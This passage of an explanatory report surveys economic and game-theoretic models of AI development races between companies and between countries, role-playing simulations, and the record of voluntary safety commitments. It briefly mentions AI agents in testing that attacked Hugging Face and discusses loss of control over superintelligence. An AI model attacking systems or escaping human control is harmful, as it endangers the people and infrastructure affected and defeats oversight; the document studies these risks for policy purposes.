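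A common rule would work most easily in the middle region. At a hazard of 3%, both companies would earn more if both paced, yet each will race if it expects the other to. A rule that changed those expectations would need little enforcement afterwards, because each company would want to follow it as long as the other did. Below 2%, the rule would have to restrain both companies against their interests. The public might still want it, since the companies in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also took society's losses into account.

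Pacing also depends on where the companies start. If they are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety sacrifices too much growth, and they race even when they would have paced had they started closer to it. With the numbers above and a hazard of 3%, two equally advanced companies would wait only if they were less than about 1.3 years of full-speed development ahead of safety, which means a pause of up to about 2.6 years. If capabilities already far exceed the means of control, the companies' interests cannot be expected to bring about the pause that is needed.

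The model also assumes that safety advances at a steady rate whatever the companies do. Faster safety progress favours pacing, with the cutoffs falling to 1% and 2.5% at g = 0.75. If safety research were almost stuck, they would rise to nearly 4% and 10%. This is discouraging because having no control solution in sight is the best reason to slow down, yet in this model it makes companies less willing to do so.

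### What hidden models do to restraint

Fudenberg and Koh also model companies that at first keep their best AI systems to themselves. In this version, a company's progress becomes visible to its rival only after a fixed lag, when it deploys the new system. A company that breaks an understanding to pace development can therefore race unnoticed for the length of the lag. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the company that broke the understanding has a lead that it never loses.

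If the hazard is high, companies can sustain pacing however long the lag, but if it is low, even a short lag makes pacing unsustainable. In between, the longest lag they can tolerate is very sensitive to the hazard. With the same numbers as before, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives nearly five years at a hazard of 3% but only about five months at 2.1%. They conclude that companies can benefit from revealing internal progress before deployment, for example through an embedded evaluator such as METR. This is a better argument for inspectors than the usual one. A company has less to gain from cheating if it knows its rival will see it, so inspection can change how fast companies want to go even if the inspector can't stop anything.

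The second version has an important gap, however, because it assumes that hidden systems create neither profit nor danger until the company deploys them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

Openness could also make the end of the race more dangerous. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025), reliable monitoring eases the pressure to race while everyone can see that nobody is close to the goal. But a company that sees its rival about to finish may rush to launch an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, so it cannot produce this last-minute rush. Which model fits better depends largely on whether the first superintelligence would permanently settle the competition.

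### Why a bigger danger may not slow anyone down

Tan's main result contradicts the idea that enough danger makes companies careful. Tan was thinking mostly of the United States and China, but the algebra is the same for two companies. Let V be the value of AGI to whoever deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe, and D the damage that each side suffers if it is not. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

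deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The damage appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a company compares them, and the company deploys if V exceeds I/π. But deployment is worth its risks to that company only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 20, these thresholds are 1.25 and 6.25. If V falls between them, the company deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling the damage to 40 raises the second threshold to 11.25 and leaves the first unchanged, so the region grows.

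A warning shot, meaning a limited disaster that shows how bad a larger one could be, would raise everybody's estimate of D. By this logic, it would not delay deployment, and it could even speed it up if each company believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose that a company rates its own chance of a safe launch at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. Going first then reduces the expected damage by 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the company would launch even a system with no commercial value. Tan attributes this kind of reasoning to Amodei, Altman and Musk, who have all justified taking part in the race by their concern about who else might win.

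The result depends on a strong assumption: if a company waits, its rival deploys at the same moment, with a system that is just as risky, so waiting achieves nothing. In Tan's formula, π rises with time spent on safety research, so a delay by both companies would reduce the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard favours pacing because a company that slows down may persuade its rival to do the same. The two papers' conclusions differ because they make different assumptions about whether one company's restraint affects the other's.

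The attack on Hugging Face was a mild warning shot, and the evidence since then is mixed. Amodei called for a slowdown and competitors supported the call, which suggests that danger makes some difference. But the same companies kept releasing more capable models.

Tan allows that a warning shot could work by prompting governments to change the payoffs. They could require a company to deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Only the company that deploys bears this cost, so it does not cancel out. To make the company wait as long as is best for both sides together, the deposit would have to be 2D, twice the damage that global ruin does to one side. Tan concedes that nobody could pay that, but smaller deposits would still make the company wait longer. Governments could also guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the numerical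 example, that share would have to be about 44%, and a winner with a superintelligence might not honour the promise.

### How much time a common rule could buy

None of these papers estimates how much longer development would take under a rule. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan models three companies as they progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the companies race, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the companies jointly, it takes 69 months, with a 6% probability.

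Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example, so neither is a finding. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and uses the model to work out what would make them do so and what would happen if they did not.

It does this by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before a company accepts the delay. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough, because the only cost of waiting is that profits come later. A racing company requires

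Nr + k(N − 1)p

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, k a measure of how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning the market, and p the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, k = 7.5% and p = 0.5, that is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25, or 33 times as much. The first term is three times the discount rate because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. The second, much larger term comes from the prize. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins it with a probability of 55% instead of a third.

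Abolishing only the contest would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. Gan warns that this share depends on the order of the calculation. If companies first had to count all the hazard they create, abolishing the contest would account for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the race carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%. The result is also somewhat circular, because Gan chose k to make the companies race at the assumed speed, so the prize had to account for whatever discounting and shared hazard could not.

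Slowing down takes a surprisingly drastic cut in research. If a company devotes a share x of its computing power to capability research, Gan's arrival formula, with his baseline numbers, gives the duration in months as

T(x) = 12 × log₂[1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)]

Halving the share from 50% to 25% multiplies the last term, 1.83, by √2, which gives 22.1 months. Halving the research effort therefore adds only about four months. The delay is small because computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a slower company reaches each later stage with more chips, and because the pace of research rises only with the square root of computing power.

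The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the share from the number of months. For 69 months, 2^(69/12) is 53.8. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 1.83 gives 28.9, whose square is about 835, and 50% divided by 835 is 0.06%, the same share as in Gan's tables. The ideal common rule in this model is therefore close to a complete halt in capability research for nearly six years.

Milder rules achieve less. The 20- and 33-month figures in the table come from the arrival formula, and the rest are Gan's own results.

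| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Duration (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| One of three cuts its share to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 20 at the other two | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
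| Common rule of 5% | 5% | 33 | 40% |
| Best common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The 5% row corresponds to Lifland and colleagues' example cap. This cap would add 15 months and nearly halve the probability of catastrophe, to 40%. That is still a terrible risk, and the cap would have to hold for nearly three years.

When one company stops nearly all its capability research, the other two slow only from 50% to 35% and finish about two months later than they otherwise would. The industry gets 27% of the benefit of a common rule. Gan stresses how small this is, but a fall from 75% to 57% would be an extraordinary achievement for one company. The result gives some support to Häggström's view that a company should take every chance of delay, whatever its rivals do. However, giving up nearly all capability research, as the company in the model does, is very different from waiting 14 days.

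Economists also disagree about how rivals respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, small acts of restraint slow rivals only if the prize is large. With three companies, it has to be worth more than three times what each would have without it. If it is worth less, the rivals speed up.

#### Audits and open publication

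Audits alone do not slow the race in Gan's model. Gan applies it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of September 2026 that provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Each company would gain as much from speeding up as before, so it would go just as fast. Audits could still make development safer. If they pushed every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would respond by putting all the rest into capability research. A common rule with the same share for safety would reduce it to 4%. The comparison is partly artificial because the racing companies leave no computing power for customers. They can do this in the model because it does not count revenue along the way, but real companies need customers to pay for the chips.

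The oddest result is that companies would slow to the pace of the best common rule, without anyone forcing them to, if they all open-sourced their capability findings immediately. No company could gain a lead by moving faster. Each company's research would also bring all of them closer to the danger together, so each would weigh the full danger against the full benefit of arriving sooner. Gan presents this as an ideal case. A delay in publication would let a company keep part of its lead, companies could keep some research secret, and foreign rivals could read the results. Making companies publish their most valuable secrets would also require a strong law, and a government with that much power could probably cap research directly.

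#### Where the calibration fails

Gan reports several cases in which no value of k makes the companies race at the assumed speed. One is a race that would take less than about 13 months. Each month is then so dangerous that finishing sooner has a safety benefit of its own, and the companies prefer either to nearly stop or to go as fast as they can. If k stays at its original value, they go as fast as they can. When the assumed race takes nine months, they finish in seven, with a 77% probability of catastrophe, compared with 63 months and 10% under the common rule. Gan's explanation of why companies race at the assumed speed therefore fails in these cases, but the argument for a common rule still holds.

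The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Discounting and the shared hazard are then enough to make companies race at least that fast, so the prize is not needed to explain it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a lower probability, 5% to 10%, although those surveys do not ask specifically about a race at full speed.

The model also makes a more basic assumption, that time makes development safer. A year of safety research at the usual level cuts the hazard of every later stage by almost two-thirds, and half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power. If researchers learned nothing over time, a delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and even the best common rule would not slow anyone down. Amodei questioned this kind of learning when he objected to the 2023 pause, arguing that the models of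 the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, for example because an AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. The 6% figure therefore already depends on fairly optimistic assumptions about whether somebody will find a way to control the AI.

### When a rule does more harm than good

Regulation can also make things worse by stopping developers from taking worthwhile risks. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers that copy whichever behaviour has the highest payoff. A safe developer advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips precautions and advances at a higher speed s, but loses everything with probability q.

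When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than anything earned on the way, making every developer unsafe brings the prize s times as fast, but each developer keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − q. Developers as a group therefore do better if all of them are unsafe when s(1 − q) > 1, or q < 1 − 1/s. An unsafe developer also takes the whole prize when it competes with a safe one, whereas two safe or two unsafe developers would split it. This extra reward keeps unsafe behaviour attractive until q reaches 1 − 1/(3s).

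Han and colleagues model a race in which skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of ruin is above 78%, developers choose safety on their own, and regulation changes nothing. Between 33% and 78%, everyone would be better off if all developers took precautions, but unsafe behaviour spreads, so regulation helps. Below 33%, in what the researchers call the innovation zone, risk-taking produces more total benefit and regulation may do harm.

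Like Fudenberg and Koh, Han and colleagues find a middle range where a rule helps the competitors themselves. The two papers differ about low risks, mainly because their models define a loss differently. In Han and colleagues' main model, an unlucky developer loses its own winnings. The results also hold when the developers share the setback, but that is still a much smaller loss than human extinction. If the loss were that large, a 50% gain in speed would not justify a 30% chance of ruin. The innovation zone is therefore a poor argument against regulating superintelligence, though it is a good reason not to apply the same rules to ordinary AI products.

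*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, a 2022 paper by the same group, modelled a way round the problem. In the model, punishing all risk-taking, even when the risk was worthwhile, suppressed useful innovation. Outcomes were better when developers could choose whether to pledge to act safely and only those who broke a pledge were penalised. This approach suits a technology in which regulators cannot tell good risks from bad ones, because developers who see a good risk can decline to pledge. But it is much less suited to a race to superintelligence, because the company most determined to win can also decline, and everyone else would share the consequences.

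## Models and simulations of competing countries

American law cannot restrain Chinese developers, so the American and Chinese governments must each decide whether to restrain their own developers without knowing what the other will do. People who want to race and people who want a treaty disagree about what kind of decision this is, and each view corresponds to a different game in game theory.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A treaty between them needs penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating. In a trust dilemma, each country prefers that both stop racing but fears being the only one to stop. A treaty then mainly needs to convince each country that the other is complying.

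### How one game turns into the other

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, ask when the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. Each country either works at a baseline speed or accelerates, which leaves less effort for reducing risk. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war.

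Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter. Two cautious countries have equal chances of winning, so each expects 6. With c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by accelerating instead of 6, and if China accelerates, it gets 5 instead of 3. China faces the same choice, so both accelerate and end up with 5 each when they could have had 6. With c = 3, only the shared cost has changed:

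| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| United States accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Now each country prefers to hold back if the other does, because 6 beats 5. This is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra prize a country can expect from accelerating alone. It is 2 in this example, so the game becomes a trust dilemma when c rises above 2. Governments could also bring about this change without anyone becoming more afraid. Even with c at 1, the game would become a trust dilemma if the loser's payoff rose above 6, for example because the winner had to share the benefits, or if the cautious country's chance of winning rose above three-eighths.

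However, fear alone cannot end a race that has already begun. Once a country's rival is accelerating, c cancels out, like the damage in Tan's model, so accelerating in reply always gains 2 in the example, even if c is 1,000. A larger c does reduce how confident each country needs to be that the other will hold back. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above 2/c, which is 67% when c is 3 and 10% when c is 20.

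Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them develops AGI. Suppose that both begin by holding back, that any breach makes both accelerate for good, and that payoffs before AGI arrives are ignored. With c = 1, a country that cheats gets 7 if AGI arrives before the other reacts and 5 if it does not, while keeping the agreement gets it 6. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 50% chance of arriving in that round. If a round is the time a rival needs to notice a breach and respond, good inspectors can shorten it and so make restraint stable, even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. But the agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer, when keeping it matters most.

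Earnings before AGI arrives can also undermine restraint. In the trust dilemma with c = 3, suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A country that accelerates alone loses 1 when AGI arrives, but on average it has nine rounds of earnings first. If its rival never responds, the country gains overall when faster development earns it more than about 0.11 extra per round. More capable AI is useful to companies and armies long before AGI, so countries probably do face this temptation.

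### When a country might pause by itself

In the RAND model, neither country ever wants to hold back while the other accelerates. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement calling for a prohibition of superintelligence.

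Each of two countries either races or pauses. A racing country is more likely to win, but if it does win, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both countries suffer a catastrophe. A country that wins after pausing is certain to stay in control. Four variables determine what the countries do:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
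- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result of the race less predictable from the gap.

Let r be the 15% risk, and let L be a country's chance of losing when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))L − 1

If its rival races, the country does best to pause anyway when

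C ≥ (W(1 − r)/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)L − 1

These thresholds produce four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption (both race), Trust (both race or both pause, depending on what each expects), Subversion (the leader pauses and the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). The next table uses their formulas to show which values of C lead to each outcome in a winner-takes-all race with σ = 0.1.

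| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 90% | below 1.0 | never | 1.0 to 3.7 | above 3.7 |

When two countries are level, a mutual pause becomes stable once C, the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning, reaches only 1.6. Anyone who thinks losing control means human extinction would put C far higher. But a mutual race also remains stable until C reaches 8.9, so level countries could stay stuck in a race that both fear.

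Subversion is the outcome that matters most for a country with a big lead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both countries raced. If it pauses while the laggard races, its chance of winning falls to 67%, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 15% to 5%. The leader prefers to pause once C reaches about 1. The laggard keeps racing because it has little hope of winning any other way. In this model, a one-sided pause can therefore be in America's interest even though, as critics rightly say, it may not stop China.

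The two papers disagree because they model the danger differently. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries are harmed if either accelerates, even if the cautious one develops AGI first. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions matter, so a cautious leader that stays ahead prevents the disaster. The second assumption fits loss of control better, as long as the race ends with the first superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, because the loser could still finish an unsafe system.

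The model also favors pausing by assuming that if both countries pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, with no risk and no penalty for the delay. This requires somebody to find a way to control superintelligence during the pause, which nobody can guarantee. If the pause went on indefinitely, pausing would look less attractive because the countries would also give up the benefits of superintelligence.

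The 15% is also a judgement. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an earlier survey gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad one. Roussel and colleagues chose a number between 10% and 31%. If the risk were 5%, the first threshold for level countries would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The risk also sets how much speed a country gains by racing, so a smaller risk means a smaller gain. Greater uncertainty about the result lowers the threshold, and doubling σ to 0.2 roughly halves it from 1.6 to 0.8. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 has about the same effect.

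Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a moratorium now, but think that the room is growing because governments and the public increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, when researchers signed public warnings, 28 countries signed a declaration at a British summit and several governments founded AI safety institutes. None of it measures how Chinese leaders weigh that danger against the prize for winning the race, and the model depends on both countries' views.

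### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build superintelligence is a mistake if the first country to build it gains a decisive military advantage and states are rational and know this. They attribute both assumptions to supporters of a race. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence.

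A decisive advantage would have to overcome the other side's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but it would need enormous data centres, and spies stole secrets even from the Manhattan Project. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

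If the same assumption is true, loss of control is also more likely. If superintelligence improved gradually, rivals could catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. Such a leap would leave researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end American democracy, which it was supposed to protect.

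A race is a trust dilemma only if each country prefers mutual restraint to winning alone. It isn't enough that both countries do badly when both race, since that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think winning alone is worse than mutual restraint because a country that races alone still risks war, loss of control and a coup.

They add that inspections would not have to be perfect. In their illustrative table, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (the table fits their text only if the second number in each cell is the row player's). With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They also suggest that rational states would hardly need enforcement. This is much too optimistic if governments disagree about the danger, or if racing brings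 large benefits before superintelligence arrives.

Katzke and Futerman also address their argument only to people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects military advantages to build up slowly can reject it and still want the United States to stay ahead of China. They recognise that this view dominates American politics, and point out that a general lead in technology does not require a race to superintelligence.

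### The argument for racing anyway

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in 2024. He wrote that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't", as Katzke and Futerman quote him. Amodei, who now wants to slow frontier AI development, argued the same year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay that opposes racing, quotes a defender who says the race is urgent because a country that loses it cannot suddenly build its own superintelligence, whereas a country under nuclear attack can retaliate with weapons it already has. The same defender thinks any treaty would be almost impossible to enforce.

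Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to the chief executive of Alibaba, who announced a roadmap to superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. One company's plan does not show that the Chinese state is racing, and Rendall and colleagues think it is not. But a Chinese company could still reach superintelligence while the United States waited.

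This case becomes stronger if the countries see the danger differently. Abraham and colleagues assume that both put the same value on c. If the United States instead puts it at 3 and China at 1, China accelerates whatever the United States does, and the best American response is to accelerate too. Mutual restraint therefore requires both governments to be frightened enough. American officials cannot be sure how frightened Chinese leaders are, and those leaders' public statements are weak evidence because a government that meant to cheat would say the same things.

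Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this view. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It also considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. The United States should then build superintelligence, despite the 10% risk to humanity. A treaty would change this only if it lowered the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%. But they argue that a treaty could do this, because China does not want an uncontrolled superintelligence either.

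Much of this dispute depends on whether losing the race would be final. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that even a superintelligence probably could not easily disarm a nuclear power, partly because a country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon also expects countermeasures to defeat such attempts. If they are right, the loser keeps its independence, W is well below 1 and there is less to gain by racing. But this also weakens part of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, because a country whose deterrent still works has less reason to attack its rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were mistaken.

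Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. Her essay appears in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

### Sabotage as a substitute for trust

Besides racing or holding back, countries can sabotage each other's projects. Root (2026) models this option for RAND in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In the model, mutual cooperation would give the United States and China the highest economic growth, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. So both choose it, as in any prisoner's dilemma.

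Root then adds the prospect of "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition more unstable. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, repeated play can help countries to cooperate. The effect depends heavily on what the countries repeat, because the threat of a renewed race may discourage cheating, while repeated sabotage gives both sides new reasons for hostility. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model only when he includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time. It would then take the form of an agreement to stop the technology from spreading.

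In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of sabotage could deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Under the arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that tries can expect its rivals to disable its project. In the first payoff table above, a country gains 1 by accelerating alone. If it expected sabotage to reduce its payoff by more than 1, it would prefer to hold back as long as its rival did, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma even without a treaty.

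That works only if rivals believe the threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that they should not, because neither country could carry it out effectively without nuclear weapons. The essay recommends mutual restraint instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become more resilient and prepare for hostile uses of AI, rather than rely on threats or mutual restraint. Under this strategy, the country would not try to win the race or slow it down. If this worked, losing the race would do less harm, so there would be less reason to race, but a more resilient country could still lose control of its own superintelligence.

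### What happens when people play the race

The equations leave out elections, spies, personal rivalries and most other things that occupy governments, but role-playing games can include them. The main published study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), covers 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

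Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, every team divides its research effort among branches of AI and chooses up to two policy actions, which may be almost anything and may be secret. The teams commit to their moves without seeing each other's, and a facilitator then decides what happens. Each team has its own victory conditions, but some outcomes make everybody lose.

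Most games had 8 to 12 players. Five had 20 to 60 players each and took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The groups that played the other games included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. In at least 10 games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 more, most were training for such work. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in the United States. Eight were online and none took place in China, so mostly Western players had to imagine what Chinese leaders would do.

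According to the summary of findings, international agreements were a recurring theme, but cooperation was hard and usually possible only after governments had taken control of their companies or formed partnerships with them. The summary does not give how often players reached an agreement. Even when the teams had agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, deception was common and trust was difficult. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) or secret algorithms among the most common events in all the games.

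Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Katzke and Futerman cite this as evidence that an American project could provoke an attack. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, however, whereas most of the models assume a single winner. Over the years, the facilitators came to believe that an agreement guaranteeing the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to success. In Abraham and colleagues' model, such a guarantee would raise B, the loser's payoff.

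These results are much weaker evidence than 43 games might suggest. They come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had written records for only 17 of the games. The same three people helped design the game, decided what the players' actions achieved and co-wrote the study. One purpose of the game was to make players aware of catastrophic risk from AI. A facilitator who believes that races lead to war may have more games end in war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

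Role-playing games can reveal moves that a modeller did not think of. If many players steal an AI model or secretly break an agreement, people drafting a treaty should expect real governments to consider doing the same. But the games cannot show how likely such moves are. Players may be more reckless than real leaders because they don't have to live with the consequences of starting a war, although they also don't face the lobbyists, voters and generals who push real leaders towards a race.

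Researchers could test particular rules by randomly assigning groups to play with or without inspectors, or with different payoffs for the loser, and counting how many agreements survived. The *Intelligence Rising* games had no such comparison. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues described their study as the first to report results from using games to anticipate the future of AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American defence think tank CNAS, found that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China had still received comparatively little rigorous attention.

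In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", based on research into ways of governing frontier AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also excluded every game that used it, though those games might have revealed the most about regulation.

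## The record of voluntary restraint

Most of the economic models predict that a company will not maintain a restraint that makes it fall behind its rivals unless they accept the same restraint. Frontier developers have been making safety promises since 2023, so their record can now be compared with that prediction.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models before release and protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on whether they had publicly shown they were keeping each promise. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting weights, the average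 was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security that it never described would get zero for security. The study therefore doesn't show how many promises the companies broke, only that outsiders often had no way to know. Keeping all eight commitments would not have slowed the race, because none of them limited how fast a company could develop AI.

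At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, each promised to publish a safety framework setting out what level of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. Read literally, this was a promise to stop, but each company chose its own limits and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

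Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies followed. The policy sorted models into safety levels with increasingly strict safeguards, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards without fully keeping that promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. It had published general thresholds for level 4, but not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Competition does not seem to have been a reason for the lapse.

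### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a more important commitment, to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. The new policy allows more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic must still delay if it has a significant lead, but only until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk or until it no longer has that lead.

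This is the clearest case of competition undermining voluntary restraint, because the company itself gave competition as a reason. The narrower duty is also awkward because it requires less delay the closer the race is, and none if Anthropic is level with a rival. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the duty would rarely require a delay of more than a few months.

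Anthropic's defenders can argue that withdrawing a promise is more honest than breaking it in a crisis. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic later in 2026 advocated a coordinated slowdown or pause instead, and argued that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. In Gan's model, a near-halt by one company also achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

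Other developers' safety policies already contained similar exceptions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was vaguer. It said that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. If every company may relax its safeguards because one rival has, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

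### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

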